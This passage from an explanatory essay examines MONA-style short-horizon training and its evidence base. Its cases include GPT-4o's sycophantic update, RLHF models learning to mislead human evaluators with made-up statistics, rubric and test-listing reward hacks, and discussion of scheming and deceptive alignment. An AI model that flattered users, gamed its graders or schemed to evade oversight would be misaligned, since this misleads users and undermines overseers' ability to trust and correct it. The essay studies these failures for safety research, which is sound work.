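Heath suggests next testing approval from trials, with either the overseer's policy or the agent's own policy finishing the episode. This would show whether safety declines steadily along the list of six constructions. Filan's diagnosis gives some reason to doubt that it does, since an overseer who foresees a little more can be less safe than one who foresees nothing. In the frozen-model experiment, one modest use of outcomes was enough to bring a hack back.

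## Evidence from chatbots: fooling the approver in a single step

Developers have years of experience with something close to MONA, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of single replies. In this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Each reply typically gets its own score, which doesn't depend on what happens later in the conversation, so RLHF optimizes approval myopically, with one reply as the step.

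MONA's designers accept the comparison and think RLHF is safer in this respect than ordinary RL over whole episodes. They point out that MONA, unlike RLHF, can also use rewards from the environment, such as whether a program passes its tests, and can optimize these over a limited horizon, beyond which it relies on approval. Chatbot raters also mostly judge whether a reply is good in itself, while MONA's overseer judges how much an action will help with the rest of a task.

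Chatbots are therefore good evidence on the failure that MONA leaves open, in which an overseer mistakenly approves a single action. They are much weaker evidence about long tasks. Conversations are short, so mistaken approvals can add up over only a few steps. Raters often work quickly and alone, without the assistants or research teams an overseer could have. The cases below also don't include the same chatbot trained over a longer horizon, so they can't show what the short horizon prevented.

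### An update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

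OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An agreeable reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so a short horizon doesn't prevent this kind of sycophancy. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

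The checks before release failed. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users. OpenAI therefore relied partly on users' immediate approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready, and a flattering model does well at both stages.

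OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might expose flattery, since a person who followed bad advice may be unhappy a month later. But rewarding later satisfaction would also reward any reply that made people dependent on the chatbot, which is the same problem that hindsight feedback has. Raters could instead judge in advance whether a reply will serve the user well, which would be closer to MONA's approval reward.

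### Wrong answers that people accepted

The GPT-4o case doesn't show how often people were fooled, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in an older experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

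The researchers used three training rewards, all meant to resemble human judgment. This is how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on public comparisons of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

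Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original model's, and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed fewer of the full set of tests than the original model's (26.8% compared with 58.3%), but its failure was harder to spot.

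When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from RL itself. An automatic stand-in for people scored the outputs during training, and the models learned to exploit it in ways that also fooled people. This matters for MONA when a trained model supplies the approval, because outputs that fool the model may also fool a person who checks its scores.

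These models had only about seven billion parameters and are very weak by today's standards, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact percentages. But the results show that a model can learn to mislead people without being capable enough to plan to.

### Language models that grade by checklist

Developers increasingly use a language model as the rater and give it a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak rater, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same replies on the same rubrics.

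At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three frontier models. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore helps a lot, but both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the reply only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

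A stronger judge also couldn't make up for the rubrics' flaws. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the replies more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The researchers ran each setup only once and relied on models for the final judgments, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

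*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known weak spots to a judge to study how a model finds them. A small model received a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own reply or using certain words. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups. On an instruction-following task, it took about 116 training steps to exploit the favored words and 478 to exploit self-praise.

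This is probably because, early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in good replies than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common. As the model's replies improved, it therefore used the favored words more, even before it learned to exploit them. If this holds generally, models will first find the exploits that look like good work, which an overseer is least likely to notice. Exploits can also considerably worsen performance. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

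Developers cannot detect this problem from the reward alone. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger independent judge's score peaked and then fell. The paper proposes leaving out some criteria at random, so that the list the model optimizes keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Both remedies could be combined with MONA, since neither depends on the optimization horizon.

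### Programs that list the expected answers

MONA's own test-writing experiment contained a single-step hack. The agent could write a program that compared its input with each of the agent's ten tests and returned the stored answer when one matched. A sorting program of this kind would pass every test without being able to sort. Because the hack happens in the last step, MONA does not discourage it.

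The agent sometimes wrote such programs. The length penalty of 0.002 per character made them less attractive, but it works only when honest code is shorter than cheating code. Suppose a program that lists ten answers takes 400 characters. It passes all the tests and scores 1, minus a penalty of 0.8, which leaves 0.2. An honest program of 100 characters that passes 70% of the tests scores 0.7 minus 0.2, or 0.5. But if the honest program needed 450 characters, it would score at most 0.1, less than the program that lists the answers.

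MONA may have helped here indirectly, because preventing the two-step hack also made the single-step hack less rewarding. The ordinary RL agent's ten identical tests required only one stored answer, while the MONA agent's more varied tests required a longer list. Other tasks may not have this connection between the two hacks.

### When the agent argues for its action

Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The explanation becomes part of what training rewards. Suppose the agent running the vending machine proposes a supplier that deserves a score of 0.4. It could look for a supplier that deserves 0.5, or describe the first one so well that the owner gives it 0.7. Training reinforces whichever change raises the score more, and writing a better description is usually easier than finding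 a better supplier.

In the reading task, the original model often argued badly for wrong answers, sometimes starting with one answer and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Forbidding explanations would not solve the problem, because people also accepted more wrong programs after training, and those came without any argument.

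Language-model judges can be fooled too. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that narrate a plan and finish with a polished confirmation even though the booking they were supposed to make failed. A judge that rewards the narration will pass them. The paper argues that a false pass is much worse than a false fail, because it can lead developers to select a bad policy, while a false fail only leads to a retry or a discarded sample. One precaution would be for the overseer to score the action first and use the explanation only to decide what to check.

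### Are single-step hacks easier to catch?

Some of this evidence supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that single-step hacks are often easier to catch than multi-step ones. A programmer can see at once that a list of stored answers is a cheat, and OpenAI recognized the flattery within days of releasing the update.

But OpenAI recognized it only after release, and the students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after spending several minutes on each. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled in the same way as evaluators. They tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been nearly perfect at finding flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs was little better than chance on code from the RLHF model.

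A hack can also fit into one reply and still be hard to detect from that reply alone. A single flattering reply may look like ordinary kindness, and the problem becomes obvious only when a model flatters everyone about everything. An overseer who scores each reply separately could approve all of them.

None of these studies compares single-step and multi-step hacks on the same task, so they don't test the claim directly. The best reason to believe it is that single steps are easier to audit. A developer can give a sample of replies to experts with unlimited time, and the evidence needed to check them is usually still available. The researchers determined the correct answers in the reading task in roughly this way. In the spreadsheet fraud, by contrast, the agent has already removed the owner's means of checking. A developer who pays for careful audits can therefore probably catch single-step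 hacks more easily than multi-step ones, but the raters who supply the everyday rewards may miss both equally often.

### Would a computer-using agent learn to fool its judges?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who previously worked at OpenAI, raised this question when the MONA paper came out. He imagined an agent taking a trillion small actions on a computer. One model would argue for each action, another would argue against it, and a third, the judge, would set the reward without seeing the consequences. He expected the agent to learn actions that looked good to the judge but were useless in practice.

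Shah asked for a concrete example and doubted that a weak agent would hack its judge. In his restaurant-booking example, from the same reply, the agent would recover from wrong clicks, so it would be inefficient rather than useless. He thought an ordinary person or a language model could oversee it without any debate. He took no position on how well it would do compared with an agent trained on outcomes.

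Caleb Biddulph, another of the paper's authors, had come up with a plan similar to Kokotajlo's but wanted to keep a person involved throughout training. The person would compare two possible next steps while AI debaters pointed out problems, for example that an impressive step only repeats something from 50,000 tokens earlier. Even a correct step would count as worse than several understandable steps to the same conclusion if the person couldn't follow it. A judge model would learn from these choices and supply the approval.

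Biddulph thought it fairly safe to assume that this combination would give useful feedback when the agent was not superhuman and its reasoning was shorter than a million tokens. He conceded that a sufficiently intelligent agent might confuse the person so thoroughly that the feedback no longer reflected real success. But he thought it was clearly easier to win undeserved approval for the result of a task lasting weeks than for one step of it.

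The chatbot evidence suggests that Kokotajlo was right to worry about weak agents, since models with four to seven billion parameters learned to exploit their judges without needing to understand what they were doing. The evidence gives less support to his prediction of uselessness, because the models trained to convince people stayed about as accurate as before, and a strong judge produced gains on some measures. Shah's point about recovery applies more to computer use than to chat. An agent that clicks the wrong link has to deal with the wrong page in its next step, whereas a chatbot may never have to deal with its wrong answer.

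The judge in Biddulph's plan keeps learning from people as the agent changes, which is one clear advantage over the rubric experiments. Those people can still be fooled, so the plan depends on how well the debaters expose misleading steps. The reading and programming evaluators had no debaters to help them, so we can't tell from their mistakes how much debaters would help.

### How large should a step be?

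Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself. Most tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a website, but that unit may be too large.

When steps are very small, judging them takes far more tokens than acting. In Kokotajlo's sketch, each action takes about ten tokens and each judgment 10,000, a ratio of a thousand to one. Shah suggested that a step could contain perhaps 100 such actions, which would lower the ratio to ten to one if a judgment still took 10,000 tokens.

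Scoring small steps separately can also hide faults in the whole. The shop's owner could score a monthly summary sentence by sentence, find every sentence true, and never notice that the summary leaves out an unpaid bill. Similarly, in the rubric experiments, the replies met more and more separate criteria while becoming worse overall. It is therefore sometimes better to score a larger unit than the smallest one available.

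A developer can measure approvers' accuracy by having experts recheck a sample of steps of each size without a time limit. These checks have to continue during training, because accuracy can fall as the model changes. In the programming task, students wrongly accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs before the model was trained and 47.9% afterward. A step size chosen using the original model's programs would have been too large for the trained model's programs.

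The rule is harder to apply when an action keeps having effects after the agent takes it. Suppose the agent writes a program that checks sales every hour and adjusts prices. Writing the program can be one step by MONA's definition, because the agent receives no new information until it finishes writing. But the program will then respond to its environment thousands of times, and the owner has to judge in advance what it will do each time. The owner could approve the program one function at a time, limit how far it may move prices, or make it stop for approval before unusual changes.

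Delegation causes a similar problem. If the agent hires a bookkeeper or instructs ten other agents, its own step may be a single sensible-looking message. Scoring only that message leaves the delegated work unchecked. If the owner waits for the finished project and rewards the message for the result, approval depends on outcomes again. Scoring every delegated agent's steps separately would avoid this, but it gives up much of the time saved by delegating. For agents far more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues expect that keeping steps short enough may be a severe constraint, and they don't know how short the steps would need to be.

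## What short-horizon training costs in capability

Training an agent over short horizons makes it easier to oversee but may make it less useful. Training with MONA almost certainly lowers the reward the agent earns. It may also worsen the agent's work and add the burden of judging every step.

### Reward, real performance and the price of judgment

Ordinary RL maximizes total observed reward and MONA doesn't, so Farquhar and colleagues call it "more or less true by definition" that MONA earns less observed reward. Ordinary RL loses this advantage only if training fails to find the highest-reward strategies.

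Whether the work itself gets worse depends on how well the observed reward tracks what the designer wants. Suppose the agent running the vending machine could learn any of these strategies:

| Strategy | Reported profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible plan the owner understands | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A brilliant plan that looks odd to the owner | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Inventing sales | $20,000 | $6,000 |

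An agent trained with MONA learns the sensible plan. If ordinary RL finds the brilliant plan but not the fraud, using MONA costs the shop $4,000. If ordinary RL also finds the fraud, its agent will learn the fraud instead, and the MONA agent will make $4,000 more than it does. The second case resembles the test-writing experiment, where MONA produced better programs despite a lower observed reward.

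Judging every step takes a lot of work. A person who spent one minute on each of the 5,000 messages in a simulated year would need 83 hours. MONA saves a little computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through the episode, but Lindner told Filan that the approval feedback probably takes more resources than this saves. In mathematics, one well-known experiment on rewarding individual reasoning steps needed 800,000 human labels. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that developers of agents can't pay for that much labeling for every task.

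Language models are much cheaper judges. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model write a checklist for judging each example conversation, at about $0.10 per conversation, or about $800 for 8,000 training examples. Another model then had to apply the checklist at every step of training, at additional cost.

MONA may make up for some of this loss by making exploration easier. In some of the team's experiments, agents found good first steps sooner because those steps earned reward immediately. The agents then got more practice at continuing from them. Lindner considers the overall effect on efficiency unsettled.

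### Move 37

In Go, nobody can fake a win, so an agent that earns less reward plays worse. Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37 as their example of what MONA might miss. They think MONA would struggle to find such a move, if it found one at all, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol is less damaging to MONA than it looks. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and when he returned he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a mistake. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan doubts that a good amateur would have rated it highly, but thinks a top player of the time might have.

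An overseer only has to recognize a good action, which is easier than inventing one. Suppose a player with 250 legal moves considers five of them and plays the one that looks best. An agent trained on that player's judgment can learn to pick the best-looking of all 250. It will sometimes play a move the player would never have considered but prefers after seeing it. It will also find the moves the player most overrates, so the improvement will be smaller than the player's scores indicate.

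MONA teaches a move only if approval ranks it above the alternatives, so seeing some merit in it isn't enough. Filan acknowledges that the experts didn't see why Move 37 was the best move and remained somewhat skeptical. If they had scored it 0.55 and a conventional move 0.60, MONA would have taught the conventional move. A similarly small difference in approval protects the shop from the spreadsheet fraud. MONA therefore discourages a brilliant plan as well as a fraudulent one if its first step looks slightly odd.

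Some discoveries are harder to recognize than Move 37. According to Filan, Go programs overturned parts of opening theory with moves that looked wrong until people followed the game about ten moves further. Ten moves is a small part of a typical game of around 200, so an overseer who could look modestly ahead might still have approved of them. Lindner suggests having a team of experts debate such moves. Lindner accepts that some exceptional moves would remain out of reach, but thinks an agent trained this way could still become significantly better than any human.

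Filan proposed testing this with a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. The program's value function would supply the approval, and the test would measure how far the trained agent could surpass the program. Lindner called this a great proposal and thought someone outside DeepMind could do it with open-source software. It was still a proposal when they spoke in 2025, and Heath's later follow-up to MONA uses the camera gridworld instead of Go.

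The best result MONA training could achieve in Go may be easy to work out. Go gives no outcome reward until the game ends, so before then a perfectly trained MONA agent would play whichever move leads to the position that the amateur program rates highest. A computer can find that move by trying every legal one, without training a new agent. A few hundred games against the amateur program would then show how much choosing moves this way improves on the program's normal play. Even a large gain would be only a rough guide to other tasks because, unlike an overseer of a business, a Go overseer can see the whole position.

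### Most per-turn training still uses later rewards

Many researchers now train language-model agents with "turn-level" credit, where a turn is one action and the response to it. This training usually isn't a direct test of MONA, although it sounds like one.

*Drowning in Routine* (2026) analyzes the two common approaches to assigning credit in tasks with a single reward at the end. Trajectory-level credit gives every turn in an episode the same score, based on how well the whole attempt went. Turn-level credit uses a value function to score each turn separately. Under both approaches, the final reward can reinforce the first turn.

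Like process supervision, giving rewards during the episode doesn't shorten the horizon. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) notes that giving rewards at each turn produces the same return as giving their sum at the end.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) mentions two other projects in which turn-level training usually worked better, particularly on long, complex tasks. This is good evidence that working out which turns mattered helps, but it shows little about the effect of ignoring later rewards.

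### Coding agents trained only on immediate reward

Two projects come closer to testing myopic optimization. In both, a model writes a program, sees some test results and tries again.

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score each program without considering earlier or later attempts. They then trained Llama models to write the highest-scoring program from any point in the exchange. Their comparison models learned by imitating whole exchanges that ended in a correct program.

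In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected exchanges of up to three turns and cut them into unfinished pieces. They then used RL to train the model to write only the next program after each piece, with the share of hidden tests that program passed as the reward. They compared their results with published results for two forms of multi-turn RL.

| Model and benchmark | Immediate reward only | Comparison |
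|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 62.3% | 57.7% (imitation) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.9% | 59.8% (imitation) |
| Qwen3 8B, LiveCodeBench | 34.9% | 30.5% and 33.1% (multi-turn RL) |

The Qwen model trained on immediate reward scored slightly lower than both multi-turn models on its first program (26.8% compared with 28.4% and 29.1%), but it was ahead after three revisions. Its training took about 68 GPU-seconds per example, compared with an estimated 214 for one of the multi-turn methods. Chen and colleagues caution that neither comparison is controlled, because the training data and setups differed, and that their time estimate leaves out collecting the original exchanges.

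These results suggest that ignoring later rewards can cost little or nothing on this kind of task. But the researchers picked a task where it should cost little. They call it *one-step recoverable*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V*(s) is the best expected return from a situation, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there, this means

−1 ≤ Q*(s, a) − V*(s) ≤ 0

A mistake therefore never loses the agent more than the largest reward for a single step. The agent can write a correct program next time, however bad the last one was. But with the vending machine, if the agent spends all its cash on drinks that nobody buys, no single good decision the next day can undo the damage.

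*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyzes agents that look k steps ahead and ignore all later rewards. In the worst case, the crucial rewards lie just past that limit, and the loss grows in proportion to the episode's length divided by k. Approval is supposed to make up for those missing rewards. The coding experiments don't test whether it can, because their step rewards come from checking whether a program is correct rather than from a forecast of how useful it will be.

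Immediate rewards also didn't protect the models from bad feedback. When Chen and colleagues gave models some incorrect tests, the models often changed working programs to satisfy them. Qwen3 8B made 229 such errors before training and 855 after, but 85 when the researchers included misleading tests in the training data. MONA isn't meant to prevent these errors, which happen within one step.

*CM2* includes something closer to approval. An eight-billion-parameter agent answered user messages taken from the example conversations and called simulated tools, while a language model checked its work against the checklists. In one version, training rewarded each turn only for its own checklist score. A turn covers everything the agent does between two user messages, so this version amounts to myopic optimization with fairly large steps.

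Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding an agent at more points could amplify errors by the judge and the simulated tools, and make training unstable. They recommend detailed criteria but few reward points. If this holds more widely, the small steps that make an agent safer could also make it harder to train. Their finished agent beat an imitation-trained version by 8 to 12 points on three benchmarks, but that measures the benefit of RL, not the capability lost by shortening the horizon.

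### How much does a longer horizon help?

Ordinary RL seems to teach agents abilities that would be hard to get otherwise. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models many attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt worked. The trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one, which should have caught up with enough attempts if training had only improved consistency. Earlier studies of single-turn tasks had not found this. The result suggests that myopic optimization could give up something valuable on long tasks, although the comparison didn't include a myopic agent.

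However, the advantage of ordinary RL may shrink as tasks get longer. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained agents on two sets of tasks, one requiring at least 10 turns and the other at least 15. With GRPO, a popular RL method that gives every turn the same credit, success fell from 67.7% on the shorter tasks to 40.6% on the longer ones. PPO reached 56.3% on the shorter tasks, but training failed on the longer ones. With the paper's own method, which makes random changes to the model's weights and favors those that improve results, success fell only from 62.5% to 53.1%. This method also scores whole episodes, so shortening the horizon isn't the only way to cope with long tasks.

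Success rates drop on longer tasks because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and needs every step to be right, it succeeds in about 11% of 10-step tasks but only 0.1% of 30-step tasks. Training on the longer tasks therefore produces almost no successes to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves in a simplified model that starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them solves this problem about as well as rewarding each step would.

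Some studies find that an intermediate length works best, but they measure different kinds of length. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to imitate a stronger model's command-line work, cutting off each example after a set number of tokens. Given eight attempts per task, the model solved 24 tasks at least once when trained on the first 4,000 tokens of each example, 29 with 12,000, and 26 with 16,000. Training on 16,000 tokens also took 43% more time than training on 12,000.

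Short examples left out the stronger model's recovery from errors, while the later parts of long examples were more varied and harder to learn from. Training on selected long examples worked better than using them all, and raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. This result is useful for selecting training examples, but it is not direct evidence about approval, because the model was copying actions and received no rewards.

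*Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that letting agents take more turns during training stopped helping after a point, even though each training step kept using more compute. A turn limit shortens the episode, but later rewards can still reinforce earlier actions within it. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Lowering the discount factor led it to the most efficient strategy, halving the range each time. The shorter horizon helped because each wasted guess reduced the discounted reward, but the final reward still reinforced early guesses.

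None of these studies compares training with and without later rewards while keeping the agent, the long task and the forward-looking approval the same. We therefore don't have a good estimate of how much capability a modern agent would lose if it were trained with MONA.

### Could the overseer do the work alone?

An overseer that can judge every action could perhaps choose the actions itself. Training an agent is worthwhile only if the agent would choose them better, faster or more cheaply than the overseer.

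Shah's evidence that the agent can outperform its overseer comes from the test-writing and loan experiments. The agent and the overseer began as the same model, and the agent's real performance rose during training, so it seems to have surpassed what the overseer could do alone. The test-writing result is weaker evidence because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

In both experiments, the agent also received information that an overseer acting alone would lack, such as whether its programs passed the tests or its loan decisions were correct. Shah acknowledges that this explains part of the improvement, but thinks real training would include such feedback too. Farquhar and colleagues didn't report a fairer comparison, in which the overseer could see the results of its own actions and undo the bad ones.

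Even an agent that never surpassed its overseer could save a lot of computation. Suppose judging one action takes 10,000 tokens and there are 20 plausible actions at each step. An overseer acting alone would use 200,000 tokens per step to compare them all, while a trained agent could predict which action the overseer would prefer and take it.

### How capable could these agents become?

Lindner is optimistic mainly because of experience advising researchers. Students often propose ideas that Lindner recognizes as great but could not have come up with. An agent trained on that kind of feedback might become a much better researcher than its overseer, and better overseers could improve it further. The agent might work for an hour and be rewarded for having a good approach, rather than work for a day and be rewarded for the result.

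This is plausible for research that experts can judge in advance. It is less convincing when a proposal's value depends on something nobody knows yet, and Byrnes raises the same worry about a stand-in with only human knowledge. Experts also sometimes like proposals that turn out badly, and training would reinforce whatever makes those proposals appealing.

Lindner hopes MONA can produce agents that are well above human level and can do valuable work, such as automating alignment research, with much less risk than outcome-based RL. Lindner doesn't claim that these agents could match the best one that outcome-based RL might produce with a good reward and some luck.

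Other cautious methods also give up some capability for safety. A *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from among the better options instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. Filan guesses that quantilizers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up, since nobody knows which level of reward is high enough to be useful and low enough to exclude hacks. Lindner sees no clear winner in theory and would like to see the two compared in practice.

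### Why developers haven't adopted it

Most training still lets the final reward reinforce every step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1, and that other values are rarely explored.

Developers complain about outcome rewards on long tasks. *COBALT*, written partly by researchers at Microsoft AI, describes them as sparse and hard to assign to particular turns. *CM2*, which involved researchers at Zoom, adds that many realistic tasks have no outcome that software can verify. But *The Horizon Gap* finds that researchers have worked more on dividing rewards among steps than on redesigning the rewards. Most of these researchers are trying to make later rewards reinforce the right earlier steps, which MONA rules out.

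No company appears to have announced that it trains long-task agents with the full method. Kokotajlo asked why not, if it produces capable agents. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, declined to speculate publicly about companies' reasons. But he thought he could suggest improvements to any leading lab, even judged by capabilities alone.

MONA's lack of adoption is weak evidence that it performs badly. Its designers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, and it requires developers to spend resources on approval and accept a lower observed reward. A company that chooses training methods by observed reward would reject MONA even when it produces the better agent.

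Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. For current systems, they advise developers who include a monitor in the reward against using full-horizon RL unless they can tolerate an agent that hides its reasoning.

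## Whether agents trained this way can still acquire long-term goals

MONA doesn't reward an agent in March for making a fraud possible in December, but the agent may have its own reasons to prepare for one. Rewards determine which behavior becomes more common during training, and the same behavior can serve many goals. An agent that keeps honest books might value honesty, want the owner's approval, or be waiting to commit fraud until nobody checks.

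Researchers call the last possibility *scheming* or *deceptive alignment*. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes how it could arise. A system with its own goal comes to understand what training rewards, and learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly. It then has a reason to score well until it is free to pursue its own goal. That goal must be long-term, because the system has to wait until training is over to pursue it.

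Ordinary RL can encourage long-term goals by rewarding agents for whatever leads to distant results. MONA removes that cause but leaves several others.

### Which long-term goals does MONA weaken?

In the bookkeeping example, an agent that wants the December reward as much as the owner's approval will suggest the spreadsheet. MONA gives it a reward of 0.3 for that, less than the 0.5 for connecting the books to the bank. The suggestion therefore becomes rarer, and training probably weakens whatever motive led to it. In the gridworld, MONA trained away a hack the agent had already learned in the same way.

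Suppose the agent wants to control the shop's money after training ends, and realizes that the developer will keep it only if it earns approval. It proposes the bank connection and gets a reward of 0.5, so MONA reinforces the choice. An honest agent would get the same reward for the same proposal. MONA therefore works against long-term goals that lead an agent to give up approval during training, but not against goals that lead it to earn approval and wait until training ends.

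MONA's rewards offer no gradual path from short-term goals to long-term ones, which is somewhat reassuring. A goal that looks one step further ahead earns no extra reward, and it loses reward whenever the agent trades approval now for something later. A longer-term goal gives the agent a reason to behave well throughout training only if it extends past the end. So a network that starts with no long-term goals is unlikely to learn to scheme in small steps. But developers apply RL to language models that have already learned a great deal and may already have such goals.

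### Goals from earlier training, and from approval itself

Language models first learn to predict text written by people with long-term plans, such as saving for retirement or building a career. To predict what these people write next, a model has to represent their plans, though it can do so without having plans of its own. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that learning human concepts so early makes those concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives. The essay's examples are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but the same reasoning would apply to ambition.

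*My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) is more optimistic. It describes pretraining as myopic and says that the resulting models appear to closely approximate the training data without having hidden goals. That may be true, but a model that approximates human writing well can imitate many characters with long-term goals, and later training could make it act like one of them.

Developers often choose a character for a model deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model successfully given such a character may pursue reward hacks that its RL training doesn't directly encourage. According to Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemed in service of long-term values, for animal welfare in some situations and to avoid long-run harm in others, though it rarely schemed overall. A long-term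 goal that operates only in certain contexts could easily go unnoticed while an agent learns to run a shop. MONA could correct it only if it affected the agent's behavior in training and the owner gave that behavior a low score.

Approval can also teach long-term goals when the overseer makes no mistakes. Mallen and Shlegeris consider developers who want an AI to advance AI research over many years. They can't measure that result in time, so they reward the AI for what they judge to be progress toward it. The AI might come to want the progress itself, because the developers designed the reward to track it. Similarly, a shop owner who approves of whatever will help the shop over the next ten years may end up with an agent that wants the shop to be doing well in ten years. The agent's goal would then conflict with the owner's if the owner decided to close the shop. In Ngo's argument about approval,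 by contrast, the overseer mistakenly approves of steps that give the agent too much power.

### How much do language models prepare for later?

MONA scores each step separately, but the same network takes every step, so training on one step can change how it acts at another. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) studies a small-scale version of this, in which each step is a single token.

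Language models are transformers, networks that predict each token partly from information they computed while reading earlier ones. Ordinary training therefore uses an error at the fiftieth token to adjust the computation at the tenth. The model can learn to compute things early that will be useful later, though it can't make its job easier by steering the text, which is fixed. Wu and colleagues call this early computation *pre-caching*. Their alternative explanation for why early computations help later is *breadcrumbs*, in which the information that helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

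To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some models myopically. The ordinary update adds up the effects of each position's computation on the error at that position and at every later one. They removed the terms for later positions, so the computation at each position was trained only to reduce the error in its own prediction.

The first experiment used an artificial task designed to require preparation. A small network read random numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. This was easy if it calculated each sine as the number arrived, before the result was useful. When every position required the sum, the error was 0.0074 with ordinary training and 1.26 with myopic training, which is no better than always answering zero. The network with ordinary training learned to prepare even when only 1% of positions required the sum.

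On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters in several ways (a lower error is better):

| Training | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

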